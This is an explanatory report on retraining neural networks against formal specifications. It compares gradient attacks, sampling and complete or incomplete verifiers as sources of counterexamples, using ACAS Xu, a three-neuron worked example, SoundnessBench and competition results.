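# Attacks and verifiers as sources of counterexamples when retraining neural networks

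## What a retraining loop is and what its two sources of counterexamples return

Counterexample-guided repair changes a trained neural network until it satisfies a formal specification, a precise statement of which outputs the network may produce for which inputs. A program searches for inputs on which the network violates the specification. Retraining then adjusts the weights to remove those violations, and the search repeats on the new weights. Researchers have worked on versions of this loop since at least 2010, mostly for safety-critical uses such as aircraft control or medical diagnosis, where high accuracy on test data does not rule out harmful errors on rare inputs.

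Falsifiers and verifiers can both supply the violating inputs. A falsifier tries inputs one at a time, by sampling or by following the network's gradient. It is fast, but its failure to find a violation doesn't prove that none exists. A verifier analyzes the whole set of inputs at once and can prove that no violation exists, but it is slow and sometimes inconclusive. How strong a claim we can make about a repaired network depends on which tool checked the final weights and what it returned.

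### Properties, counterexamples and the margin

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) defines the subject's basic terms. N(x) is the network's output on input x. A *property* consists of an input set X and an output set Y, and the network satisfies it if N(x) lies in Y for every x in X. A *specification* is a collection of properties that the network must all satisfy. A *counterexample* is an input in X whose output falls outside Y.

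The usual test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In it, 45 small networks totaling less than 3 MB can replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Each network receives five numbers about an encounter with another aircraft (the distance ρ, two angles, the aircraft's own speed and the intruder's speed) and computes a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system recommends the advisory with the *lowest* score.

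Katz, Barrett and colleagues formulated ten properties for these networks and checked them with the solver they describe in *Reluplex* (2017). Their property φ₂ concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower. Its input set is

ρ ≥ 55947.691, own speed ≥ 1145, intruder speed ≤ 60,

with both angles free. For all such inputs, clear of conflict must not receive the highest score. In other words, it must not be the advisory that the network recommends least.

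To search for violations, a program needs a number that tells it how close an output is to breaking the property. That number is the *satisfaction function* s, computed from the output and negative exactly when the property is broken. With y₁ as the score for clear of conflict, the one for φ₂ is

s(y) = max(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅) − y₁.

If, for example, clear of conflict scores 0.30 and the highest of the other four scores is 0.28, then s = −0.02 and the input is a counterexample. A tie gives s = 0, which still satisfies the property. The formula is best copied from *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021), because the later paper includes y₁ in the maximum, which would mean s could never be negative. When a property combines several inequalities, each "and" becomes a minimum and each "or" becomes a maximum, so one number is always enough to check the whole property.

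The *margin* is the smallest value of s(N(x)) over the input set X. The network satisfies the property if and only if the margin is at least zero, so attacks and verifiers can be compared by the bounds they give on the margin. Evaluating s(N(x)) at any input in X gives an upper bound, and a single negative value shows that the network violates the property. Proving that the network satisfies the property requires a lower bound of zero or more, which evaluating individual inputs can't provide because X contains infinitely many.

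A counterexample shows only that the network violates the property. Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested φ₂ on 36 networks, and it failed on 35. *Reluplex* describes this as acceptable behaviour that comes from the networks' strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. So it is worth checking that the property is what one wants before retraining on a counterexample, because the loop will enforce the property even if it is badly chosen.

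### The loop, step by step

SpecRepair, a tool by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, is a fairly typical implementation. It starts from a trained network with weights θ, the network's training data and original loss function L(θ), and a specification. If the training data aren't available, as with ACAS Xu, it samples inputs at random and uses the original network's outputs as the targets.

1. Search. For each property, minimise s(N(x)) over the input set. Any x with a negative value is a counterexample.
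2. Add the counterexamples x₁, …, xₙ to the training problem as penalties. The new loss is L(θ) + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −s(N(xᵢ))), where each weight μᵢ starts at 1. A counterexample that the network now handles correctly adds nothing to the loss. One that it still gets wrong adds an amount proportional to the size of the violation.
3. Retrain, starting from the current weights. Afterwards run the network on the listed counterexamples, double μᵢ for each one that still breaks its property, and train again until none does.
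4. Search again, on the new weights.
5. Stop when the search returns nothing. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The original loss stays in the sum because repair also aims to keep the network good at its task. A network that gives the same harmless output for every input may satisfy a specification perfectly and still be useless.

Step 2 can use either penalties or constraints. Boetius and colleagues analyse the loop with constraints, minimising a performance measure J(θ), such as the training loss or the distance from the old weights, subject to s(N(xᵢ)) ≥ 0 for every counterexample xᵢ found so far. The intended problem imposes this constraint for *every* x in X, which makes infinitely many constraints. The loop replaces them with a finite list that grows each round.

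Retraining therefore enforces the constraint only at the listed points. Changing the weights also changes the output at other inputs and can create new violations there, so step 4 is necessary. If the last search proved that the margin is at least zero, the final weights also minimise the full problem, because weights that are optimal under some of the constraints and satisfy all of them are optimal under all of them. This argument fails if the last search found no counterexample but didn't prove that none exists.

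The loop may also never stop. Boetius and colleagues prove that it stops for linear regression models, linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons, provided that the specifications are linear and each round adds the worst violation. They also give an example of a network with an unbounded input set on which it can run forever. As of 2023, they had not determined whether it always stops for ordinary networks with bounded input sets, which is the case that matters in practice. Their experiments are mildly reassuring, since repairs failed because time ran out or because retraining could not remove a counterexample, and the number of rounds never grew suspiciously large.

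### A network small enough to check by hand

The ACAS Xu networks have 300 hidden neurons each, too many to follow on paper. A network with three is enough to show most of what can go right or wrong. It has one input x in [0, 1], the property is f(x) ≥ 0, and

f(x) = 0.2 − w[ReLU(x − 0.60) − 2ReLU(x − 0.61) + ReLU(x − 0.62)], with w = 30,

where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise.

The bracket is a small triangular bump. All three terms are zero up to x = 0.60. Between 0.60 and 0.61 only the first term is active, so the bracket rises with slope 1 to a height of 0.01. The second term then changes the slope to −1, and the bracket falls back to zero at 0.62. After that, the third term keeps it at zero, since (x − 0.60) − 2(x − 0.61) + (x − 0.62) = 0.

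So f is flat at 0.2 everywhere except for a V-shaped dip between 0.60 and 0.62. At the bottom of the dip

f(0.61) = 0.2 − 30 × 0.01 = −0.1.

The output is negative only where the tent is higher than 0.2/30 = 1/150, which is for x between 0.60 + 1/150 and 0.62 − 1/150, or roughly 0.6067 to 0.6133. This interval has width 0.02 − 2/150 = 1/150. The satisfaction function here is the output itself, and the margin is −0.1.

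This network is simple enough to run the loop by hand. Suppose that retraining may change only w and keeps it as close to 30 as the constraints allow, and that the first search returns x = 0.607. The tent has height 0.007 there, so the constraint is 0.2 − 0.007w ≥ 0 and w drops to about 28.57. The point x = 0.607 is no longer a counterexample, but f(0.61) is still about −0.086. If the second search returns x = 0.61, the constraint becomes 0.2 − 0.01w ≥ 0 and w drops to 20. Now f is zero at 0.61 and positive everywhere else, so the property holds with a margin of exactly 0.

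### What each tool can return

A *falsifier* is any search that can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist. Examples are sampling and projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard gradient attack, which the repair literature also calls BIM. A falsifier either returns a counterexample or reports that it found none. On the network above, a falsifier that tried only x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 would compute 0.2 all eleven times and find no counterexample.

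A *verifier* returns one of three answers: "proved", "violated" with a counterexample, or "unknown". Solvers often report "SAT" or "UNSAT" instead. Because they search for an input that breaks the property, "SAT" means that such an input exists and "UNSAT" means that the property holds. An *early-exit verifier* stops at the first counterexample it finds, while an *optimal verifier* returns the one that breaks the property most. In the pencil example, an early-exit verifier could have returned 0.607, and an optimal one would have returned 0.61 straight away.

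A verifier is *sound* if every "proved" it returns is true, and *complete* if it decides every query given enough time. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown" however long it runs. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) explains that such a verifier computes an approximation of the outputs the network can reach. If every output in the approximation satisfies the property, so does the network. If some output violates the property, the result is inconclusive, because the network itself may never produce that output. Incomplete verifiers therefore often answer "unknown" for networks that satisfy the property.

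Complete verifiers can also time out, which for someone running the loop means the same as "unknown". The algorithm in *Reluplex* is complete, but its implementation timed out on 4 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks for property φ₁, which bounds the clear-of-conflict score.

A verifier's "proved" can apply to either of two versions of the network. The *real-valued model* is the network as a mathematical function, computed without rounding. The *deployed network* is the network as it runs in a given number format on given software and hardware. Most verifiers analyze the real-valued model, and rounding can make the deployed network behave differently. A *certificate* is the claim, based on a verifier's "proved", that fixed weights satisfy a fixed specification.

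| Answer | Returned by | What one may believe | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing found | Falsifier | The inputs it tried satisfy the property | Every other input in the set |
| Violated | Falsifier or verifier | These weights break the property at the returned input, once a run of the network on it confirms this | Whether other inputs break it too, or break it by more |
| Proved | Sound verifier | For these weights, no input in the set breaks the property in the real-valued model | The deployed network, and any weights that come out of further training |
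| Unknown, or timeout | Verifier | Nothing either way | Whether the property holds |

"Violated" is much the easiest of these answers to check, because it takes only one run of the network on the returned input. The yearly competition for verifiers bases its rules on this. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers usually do not know the right answer beforehand. When two tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the one that claims a violation, and the organisers run the network on the input it submitted. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none and a wrong answer loses 150. This scoring is sensible for a repair loop too, because an "unknown" means another round or a longer time limit, while a false "proved" ends the loop with a broken network.

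The sources use "sound" in two senses. Boetius and colleagues call a counterexample search sound when it computes valid upper bounds on the margin, which means that the violations it reports are real. PGD is sound in this sense. This report uses only the usual sense, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang also follow, where soundness is about "proved" answers, and PGD never gives one. The repair paper by Boetius and colleagues defines a falsifier as "sound but incomplete", and a reader who gave "sound" its usual meaning there would mistake a search that finds no counterexample for a proof. The paper also reserves "verifier" for complete tools, while this report includes incomplete tools that can answer "proved".

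## Searching for violations by sampling and gradient attack

Falsifiers differ only in how they choose the next input x at which to evaluate s(N(x)). Because they run the network instead of analysing it, they work on any architecture and can attack the deployed network as easily as a research copy.

### Uniform sampling

The simplest falsifier draws x uniformly at random from X. If X is a box, as it is for ACAS Xu, this means drawing each input independently and uniformly between its lower and upper limits.

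The three-neuron network f shows what this costs. Its output is negative only on an interval of width 1/150, inside the dip between 0.60 and 0.62. One sample therefore misses the violation with probability 149/150, and 100 samples all miss it with probability

(149/150)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.51.

So 100 samples do about as well as a coin toss. It takes 689 to push the chance of a miss below 1%.

Evenly spaced points are more efficient here, because any grid with a spacing below 1/150 has a point inside the interval, and 152 points are enough. But choosing the spacing requires knowing how wide the violation is. The number of points also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the same spacing over five inputs takes 152⁵ points, or about 80 billion.

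Random sampling has a similar problem with dimension. Suppose the violating region spans a tenth of the range of every input. With five inputs, it fills one part in 100,000 of the box, and a computer can find it by sampling in seconds. With the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image, it fills one part in 10³⁰⁷², and no practical amount of sampling will find it.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD uses the slope of the satisfaction function to decide where to go next. From a current point xₖ it computes

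xₖ₊₁ = Π_X( xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓ s(N(xₖ))) ).

The gradient ∇ₓ s(N(xₖ)) gives, for each input, the rate at which s changes as that input increases. The sign function reduces each rate to +1, −1 or 0. Subtracting α times this sign moves each input by α, the *step size*, in the direction that lowers s. The *projection* Π_X then replaces the result with the nearest point of X. If X is a box, the projection clips each input to its bounds. For example, if a step on the ACAS Xu property φ₂ takes the aircraft's own speed below 1145, the projection sets it back to 1145.

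A full attack repeats this from many starting points:

1. Draw a start x₀ uniformly from X.
2. Compute s(N(xₖ)). If it is negative, return xₖ as a counterexample.
3. Otherwise apply the update, and go back to step 2 until the run has used up its steps.
4. Restart from a new random x₀. After the last restart, report that the search found nothing.

On f, an attack starting at 0.603 with a step size of 0.002 finds a violation in two steps. The slope there is −30, so the update moves x to the right, first to 0.605, where f is still 0.05, and then to 0.607, where f is −0.01. If the attack continues looking for a worse violation, it reaches 0.609, overshoots the minimum at 0.61, and then alternates between 0.611 and 0.609. A smaller step would bring it closer to the minimum. A larger step can make the attack fail. With α = 0.05, the first step moves x to 0.653, where the network is flat again.

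The gradient is zero everywhere outside the dip (0.60, 0.62), so an update there leaves x unchanged. The attack therefore finds a violation only from a start inside the dip, where it succeeds as long as the step is shorter than the violating interval. Each start succeeds with probability about 2%, so 100 restarts all fail with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

This is better than the 51% for 100 samples, but a restart takes more computation than a sample. If every restart runs for ten steps, the attack runs the network 1,000 times, not counting the extra work for the gradients. With 1,000 uniform samples, the chance of missing the violation would be only about 0.1%, so sampling is the better attack on a one-input network with a flat output.

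PGD is worth the extra computation on networks with many inputs, because one gradient gives a useful direction for all of them at once. If s slopes towards a violation over a large part of X, PGD can reach the violation from anywhere in that part, even if the violating region is tiny. PGD also remains more effective than sampling as a repair progresses. Suppose retraining has reduced the weight w in f from 30 to 21. The output at 0.61 is then −0.01 and the violating interval has shrunk to a width of about 0.00095, so 100 samples now miss it 91% of the time. The dip still starts at 0.60 and ends at 0.62, so a PGD start succeeds as often as before, as long as the attacker also shortens the step. An attack with a fixed step size may stop finding violations because the remaining ones have become too narrow for it.

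### Global optimisation

PGD can only move downhill from its starting point, whereas a global optimiser compares values of s across X and evaluates more points where s is low. It needs no gradients, so s(N(x)) can be a black box. SpecRepair (Bauer-Marquart et al.), for instance, applies an off-the-shelf optimiser to this function.

SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 verifier competition, searches for counterexamples in stages. According to Ladner and colleagues, it first runs the network on a Sobol sequence, a list of points that fills a box more evenly than random draws do, and returns any counterexample it finds. If it finds none, it picks the regions with the most extreme outputs. It refines these with particle swarm optimisation, in which a population of candidate points moves towards the best ones found so far, and with a local optimiser that stays within the box. Finally, it searches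 around each optimum.

None of this helps on f until a point lands in the dip, because every point outside it returns the same value, 0.2. If the optimiser starts with 100 random points, they all miss the dip 13% of the time, as with PGD. Once a point lands inside, refinement should lead to the worst violation, at x = 0.61. Boetius and colleagues assume in their termination proofs that the counterexample is the worst violation, but an optimiser can't guarantee that it has found it.

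SobolBox also answers "proved" when the range of outputs it has found contains no violation, which a falsifier shouldn't do. That range comes only from the inputs it tried, so the true range may be wider, and its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. In the competition, SobolBox gave 115 of them on ACAS Xu, where the leading verifiers settled all 186 queries, and none was wrong. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, the organisers credited it with nine correct "proved" answers, while no verifier managed more than eight. An unrefuted "proved" counts as correct, so some of the nine may be false.

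### What an empty search is worth

Uniform sampling is the one method here whose failure to find a violation supports a precise claim. Let p be the share of the sampling distribution that violates the property. N independent samples all miss the violating region with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). If p were larger than ln(1/d)/N, this probability would be below d. After N samples without a violation one can therefore state, with confidence 1 − d, that

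p ≤ ln(1/d)/N.

For 10,000 samples and 99% confidence, d is 0.01 and the bound is ln(100)/10,000 ≈ 0.00046, or about one input in 2,200. The argument requires no assumptions about the network, so it holds for networks of any size.

The sampling bound limits how *often* the network violates the property but leaves open how badly. If the dip in f were a thousand times narrower and just as deep, the violating share would fall to 1/150,000, and 10,000 samples would miss it about 94% of the time. The bound of 0.00046 would then be true even though the margin was still −0.1, and it would remain true if the dip went down to −1,000. The bound is irrelevant to a property that has to hold on every input. It also gives little assurance if someone picks inputs to cause a failure, or if a control system tends to steer itself into the violating region.

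The share of inputs that violate the property also depends on the distribution sampled. Uniform samples from the ACAS Xu input box estimate the share of the box that violates the property, but real encounters between aircraft may cluster in a small corner of it. Estimating the failure rate in operation requires sampling inputs as they occur in operation.

The samples used for the bound must be drawn after the weights are final, because the derivation requires them to be independent of the weights. Points that the loop has used for retraining aren't independent. Retraining continues until the network handles those points correctly, so they would show no violations, whatever p is. In the extreme case, a large network could memorise the right answer at 10,000 listed points and violate the property almost everywhere else.

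Drawing fresh samples after each retraining still leaves a smaller problem. If the loop stops at the first batch without violations, a bad network has several chances to pass by luck. Dividing d by the maximum number of rounds corrects for this. With 20 rounds, 10,000 samples per round and 99% confidence overall, the bound becomes ln(2,000)/10,000 ≈ 0.00076. The correction is small, so there is no good reason to leave it out.

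A failed PGD run gives no such bound, because its points aren't drawn independently. With 100 restarts of 100 steps each on f, the attack evaluates 10,000 points, but every run that starts where f is flat evaluates the same point at each step. At most, the 100 random starts count as a sample, and 100 samples only bound the violating share by 4.6%. An attack that always starts from the centre of X, or from a training example, doesn't give even that bound.

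One might still expect a strong attack to find whatever violations there are, bound or no bound.

### SoundnessBench: violations hidden from attacks

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks in which strong attacks fail even though a violation exists. They did this to test verifiers, because a false "proved" can go unnoticed when no other tool finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported as proved every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, an architecture for images, and these results later turned out to be unsound.

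This gap hasn't closed. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 the tool ACT reported all 200 queries of the vision transformer benchmark as proved, while the next best tool proved 123. ACT's results may well be correct, but the competition has no way to check them, since no tool has found a counterexample.

All the properties in SoundnessBench concern robustness. Each requires the network to assign an input x₀ the same class when every coordinate changes by at most ε, which is 0.2 or 0.5. For each network, Zhou and colleagues drew 20 random inputs with 10, 25 or 75 coordinates and gave each a random label from two classes. For ten of these inputs, they also picked a point, called the planted counterexample, near a corner of the box of allowed changes and tried to make the network misclassify it.

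The training loss has two parts, which pull against each other. The first makes the network get the planted points wrong. At each of them it adds

max(0, z_right − z_wrong + 0.01),

where z_right and z_wrong are the scores of the right and the wrong class. This term falls to zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so training has no reason to increase the lead. An ordinary classification loss would keep increasing it, and Zhou and colleagues found that this makes the planted points easier to attack.

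The second part, adversarial training, attacks the network during training and teaches it the right class at the points the attack reaches. It covers all 20 inputs and uses PGD with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps. Training only on the newest attack points tended to undo what the network had learned from earlier ones, so the loss averages over the points from the last 300 rounds.

Both refinements were necessary. With both, an average of 6 to 10 of the ten planted counterexamples stayed hidden on four convolutional networks. Without the cap on the lead, the average was at most 1.2. When the adversarial part used only the newest attack points, the average was zero.

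The 26 finished networks misclassify all 260 planted points, as intended. Zhou and colleagues then attacked each query with AutoAttack, which combines several attack methods, and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, or five million gradient steps in total. These attacks broke 54 of the queries and failed on the other 206, even though every query had a violation and the networks had as few as ten inputs. The benchmark consists of these 206 queries and 260 others without a planted counterexample, so that developers of verifiers can't assume that every query has one.

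The planted points lie very close to inputs that the network classifies correctly. Zhou and colleagues used ordinary PGD to measure the distance on two of the networks. In the coordinate that changes most, it averaged 0.00026 on a network with ε = 0.5 and 0.00073 on one with ε = 0.2. If the violating region in the first network were a cube reaching 0.00026 in each direction, it would fill about one part in 10⁸² of the 25-dimensional box. The real region may be longer in some directions, but sampling has no realistic chance of hitting a region anywhere near that small.

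The benchmark also exposed false proofs from verifiers, as intended. The tests covered α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each with two ways of splitting a query into smaller ones, along with PyRAT and the 2023 and 2024 versions of Marabou. For queries with a known counterexample, the paper's percentages and counts give the following totals.

| Network | Verifier | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 25 inputs, ε = 0.5 | α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 9 of 9 |
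| | α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 6 of 9 |
| | NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 9 of 9 |
| | NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 3 of 9 |
| Average pooling, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, either way | 1 of 1 |
| Tanh activations, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | Marabou 2023 | 10 of 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs, ε = 0.2 | Marabou 2023 | 9 of 10 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | Marabou 2023 | 10 of 10 |

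The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT have the same cause. Both compute their bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. An average pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the mean of each window. auto_LiRPA assumed that the window always moves by its own width. In these networks it didn't, so the library computed wrong bounds without warning. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Huan Zhang, who co-wrote the paper, also co-leads the α,β-CROWN team.

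Marabou's developers suspect that its results stem from its interaction with Gurobi, an external optimisation solver, but the specific cause is unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, though neither could handle the vision transformers.

The pooling bug is the worst case for a repair loop because the attacks find no violation and the verifier returns "proved", yet the network still has one. Running a second verifier wouldn't necessarily have helped, since α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared a library and therefore returned the same result.

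A verifier that passes SoundnessBench may still be unsound. Zhou and colleagues put artificial bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested the modified verifiers on four of the benchmark's networks. In one experiment, the verifier skipped a random fraction of the subproblems it was supposed to check. It gave its first false proof only when that fraction reached 38 to 45%, depending on the network and the tool.

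### How often attacks miss violations in ordinary networks

The obvious objection to SoundnessBench is that its violations are artificial. The training loss is designed to preserve them and make them hard for PGD to find, and nobody trains networks for practical use that way.

The objection is partly right. A repair loop that relies on PGD can hide violations from PGD, because it retrains on whatever PGD finds and stops when PGD finds nothing. It usually has nothing that preserves the violation, but the original loss can do this if the training data contradict the property. The ACAS Xu networks violate φ₂ because they prefer to repeat the previous advisory, and a loss that rewards agreement with the original network will push towards that behaviour during repair. The same conflict can therefore arise by accident, though how often it does is an empirical question.

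The best evidence of which violations PGD misses comes from SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition. It runs PGD first and then tries to prove the property with an incomplete method, so all of its counterexamples come from PGD. The organisers ran it on the same queries as the leading verifiers, and Ladner and colleagues report the results.

On seven benchmarks without planted violations, the leading verifiers settled every query, so if their proofs are correct, the true number of violations is 777. PGD found 768 of them. This total slightly overstates how well PGD does, since 662 of the violations come from a single benchmark, safeNLP, which uses small networks that classify sentences. On the other six benchmarks, PGD found 106 of 115.

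The safeNLP result is still informative because PGD found all 662 violations in networks that had gone through adversarial training with PGD. If such training regularly hid violations from PGD, it would likely have hidden some in these networks.

All nine misses were on ACAS Xu, where PGD found 38 of 47 violations. A retraining loop that relied only on this attack would have passed nine cases in which a network violated its property. A better attack might have caught most of them. On at least five of the nine, α,β-CROWN returned a counterexample within half a second, which suggests that those violations weren't hard to find. Ladner and colleagues don't give SuperSimple's number of restarts or its step size, so its misses may reflect its settings more than the limits of PGD.

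The next table compares it with two other tools. NNV, a verifier, begins each query by simulating the network on a fixed number of inputs. Its later analysis can also find violations, so its counts may include some that sampling missed.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Most violations found by any tool | SuperSimple (PGD) | SobolBox (global optimisation) | NNV (simulation first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
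| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 | 38 | 42 | 47 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 662 | 662 | 203 | 645 |
| CIFAR100 images | 3,072 | 33 | 33 | not entered | 12 |
| TinyImageNet images | 9,408 | 39 | 35 | not entered | 10 |

The pattern roughly fits the calculation about dimension. Methods that spread points over the whole box beat PGD when there are five inputs, but PGD is far ahead on images. The time limits differ between benchmarks, from 20 seconds on safeNLP to 116 on ACAS Xu, so rows can be compared only approximately. Still, it seems worth running both kinds of search on a small network, since sampling takes little computation there.

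Two further benchmarks directly test how often PGD misses violations, because their creators used PGD to choose the queries. The first contains networks that predict how to run a power grid. Its creators adjusted the size of the allowed changes and the threshold for a violation until a simple PGD attack found nothing. Three verifiers each found six violations among its 69 queries, and α,β-CROWN proved that 62 of the rest had none. PGD had therefore missed a violation in about one in eleven queries, although nobody had trained these networks to hide violations.

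The other is the vision transformer benchmark, which excludes every query on which a much more thorough PGD attack, with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, found a violation. No tool found a violation among the remaining 200 queries, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them. This evidence suggests that when a thorough attack finds no violation in an ordinary network, there usually is none, while a quick attack misses violations often enough to matter. Readers need to know the number of restarts, the number of steps and the step size to judge a result based on attacks alone.

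The 2026 competition also included a new version of SoundnessBench with 60 queries. SuperSimple's PGD found none of its violations, while α,β-CROWN found 45. A tool that splits the input set and checks the pieces can therefore find violations that a plain gradient attack misses.

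## Querying a complete or incomplete verifier

A verifier proves a property by finding a lower bound of zero or more on the margin. A negative bound doesn't settle whether the property holds, because the true margin may be well above the bound. Most of the work in verification therefore goes into bringing the bound closer to the margin.

### Intervals and linear relaxation

*Interval bound propagation* replaces each neuron's value with a range, starting from the input ranges and moving forward one layer at a time. The lowest value of a weighted sum uses the low ends of inputs with positive weights and the high ends of inputs with negative weights. A ReLU then raises any negative end of its range to zero.

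On the three-neuron network f, with x in [0, 1], the three ReLUs have the ranges [0, 0.40], [0, 0.39] and [0, 0.38]. The lowest value of f combines the top of the first and third ranges with the bottom of the second. With w = 30 this is

0.2 − 30(0.40 − 2 × 0 + 0.38) = −23.2.

The same calculation for the highest value gives 23.6, so the verifier returns "unknown". The true range of f is −0.1 to 0.2. The interval bounds are so loose because they don't account for all three neurons receiving the same x. The first and third ReLUs reach their highest values only at x = 1, while the second is zero only up to x = 0.61.

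The verifier still returns "unknown" even after a successful repair. With w = 19, the lowest point of the dip is f(0.61) = 0.2 − 0.19 = 0.01, so the property holds, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.2 − 19 × 0.78 = −14.62.

*Linear relaxation* keeps x in the bounds. Let z be the input to a ReLU, with a range [l, u] that includes both negative and positive values. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, give the two straight lines that enclose it:

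k · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any k between 0 and 1.

A ReLU is *unstable* if the range of its input z includes both negative and positive values. If the range has only one sign, the ReLU is *stable* and needs no approximation, because it equals either z or zero throughout the range.

All three ReLUs in f are unstable on [0, 1]. The upper lines for the first and third are 0.40x and 0.38x, and the lower line for the second is k(x − 0.61). Putting these into f gives

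f(x) ≥ 0.2 − w[0.78x − 2k(x − 0.61)].

With k = 0, the right side is lowest at x = 1, where it equals −23.2 for w = 30, no better than the interval bound. With k = 0.39, the terms in x cancel and the bound becomes 0.2 − 0.4758w, which is the tightest this relaxation gives over the whole range. The bound is −14.07 for w = 30 and −8.84 for w = 19, so the verifier still returns "unknown" for w = 19.

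This looseness also affects real networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed the smallest change that makes a small network misclassify an image of a digit. The best lower bound from an incomplete verifier was less than half the true value, so a network that tolerates changes of 0.1 could be proved robust only to changes of up to about 0.05.

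### Branch and bound

A verifier can tighten its bounds by splitting the query into pieces. *Branch and bound* repeats four steps:

1. Compute a lower bound on s over the piece.
2. If the bound is zero or more, close the piece.
3. Otherwise, run the network at a candidate point in the piece, usually where the bound is lowest. If s is negative there, the point is a counterexample.
4. If it isn't, split the piece in two and start again on each half.

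The property holds once every piece is closed.

The split can divide the range of an input, or it can divide on a ReLU, so that the ReLU is active (z ≥ 0) in one half and inactive (z ≤ 0) in the other. Three ReLUs have eight on-off patterns, but in f only four of them can occur, because the second ReLU can't be active unless the first one is. Each pattern leaves a straight line:

| Range of x | Active ReLUs | f(x) with w = 30 | Minimum |
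|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.60 | none | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.60 to 0.61 | first | 0.2 − 30(x − 0.60) | −0.1 at x = 0.61 |
| 0.61 to 0.62 | first and second | 0.2 − 30(0.62 − x) | −0.1 at x = 0.61 |
| 0.62 to 1 | all three | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A straight line over an interval has its minimum at one end, so the exact margin is −0.1, at x = 0.61. With w = 19, the same calculation gives a margin of 0.01, which proves the property.

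A good verifier rarely has to check all the patterns. Splitting f on the second ReLU alone divides the range at 0.61, and linear relaxation then gives the exact bound, 0.2 − 0.01w, on both halves. For w = 19, this one split raises the bound from −8.84 to 0.01. The choice of ReLU matters, because splitting on the first one instead verifies the left half but leaves a bound of −0.17 on the right, so the verifier has to split again.

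Splitting the input works with any kind of bound, but loose bounds need many more pieces. To the right of 0.62, f is constant and linear relaxation is exact, while plain intervals on a piece of width d give a lower bound of only 0.2 − 2wd. For w = 19, this bound is positive only when the pieces are narrower than about 0.0053, so proving that f is positive there takes 73 pieces.

A verifier that splits on ReLUs is complete because the number of activation patterns is finite, so the splitting always ends. Repeatedly halving the input range is not guaranteed to end. With w = 20, for example, the margin is exactly zero, and plain intervals would give a negative bound on the piece around 0.61 however small it became. Even a finite number of patterns can be far too many to check, though. The 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network have 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰.

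### Mixed-integer programming and SMT solving

A mixed-integer linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints, with some of the variables restricted to whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues describe each unstable ReLU, with input z and output y, by the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), a = 0 or 1.

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. The program therefore describes the network exactly, and its minimum is the margin.

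A general-purpose solver finds this minimum by branch and bound. It first allows every a to take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. On f with w = 30, the minimum of that program is −14.07, the same value the best linear relaxation gives. The solver then sets one a to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and continues until the bounds meet.

A verifier's running time depends much more on the number of unstable ReLUs than on the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers that each had 4,804 ReLUs but were trained differently. In a small box around a test image, the first had 121 unstable ReLUs on average and took 3.5 seconds to verify, while the second had 546 and took 136 seconds.

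It therefore makes sense to spend time on the ranges [l, u] before solving the main problem. Tjeng and colleagues computed them with intervals first and used the slower linear programs only for ReLUs that intervals left unstable. When they computed ranges for all possible images instead of the box around each one, the average time on the first network rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

Ma and colleagues say solver-based verification is limited to networks with hundreds of neurons. That seems too low as a general rule, since Tjeng and colleagues handled a network with 107,496 ReLUs and ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. But their input boxes were small, leaving fewer than 2,000 ReLUs unstable on average. The ACAS Xu property φ₂, by contrast, leaves both angles free, so even a network with 300 ReLUs can be hard to verify.

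A *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver searches for values that satisfy a list of constraints. For a verification query, these are the input set, the network's equations and the negation of the property. Reluplex first solves the linear constraints, ignoring the ReLUs. It then corrects the ReLU equations that fail, one at a time, and splits only on those that keep failing. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes its successor, Marabou, as combining a convex optimisation procedure with bounds on the neurons, and splitting queries so that several processors can work on them.

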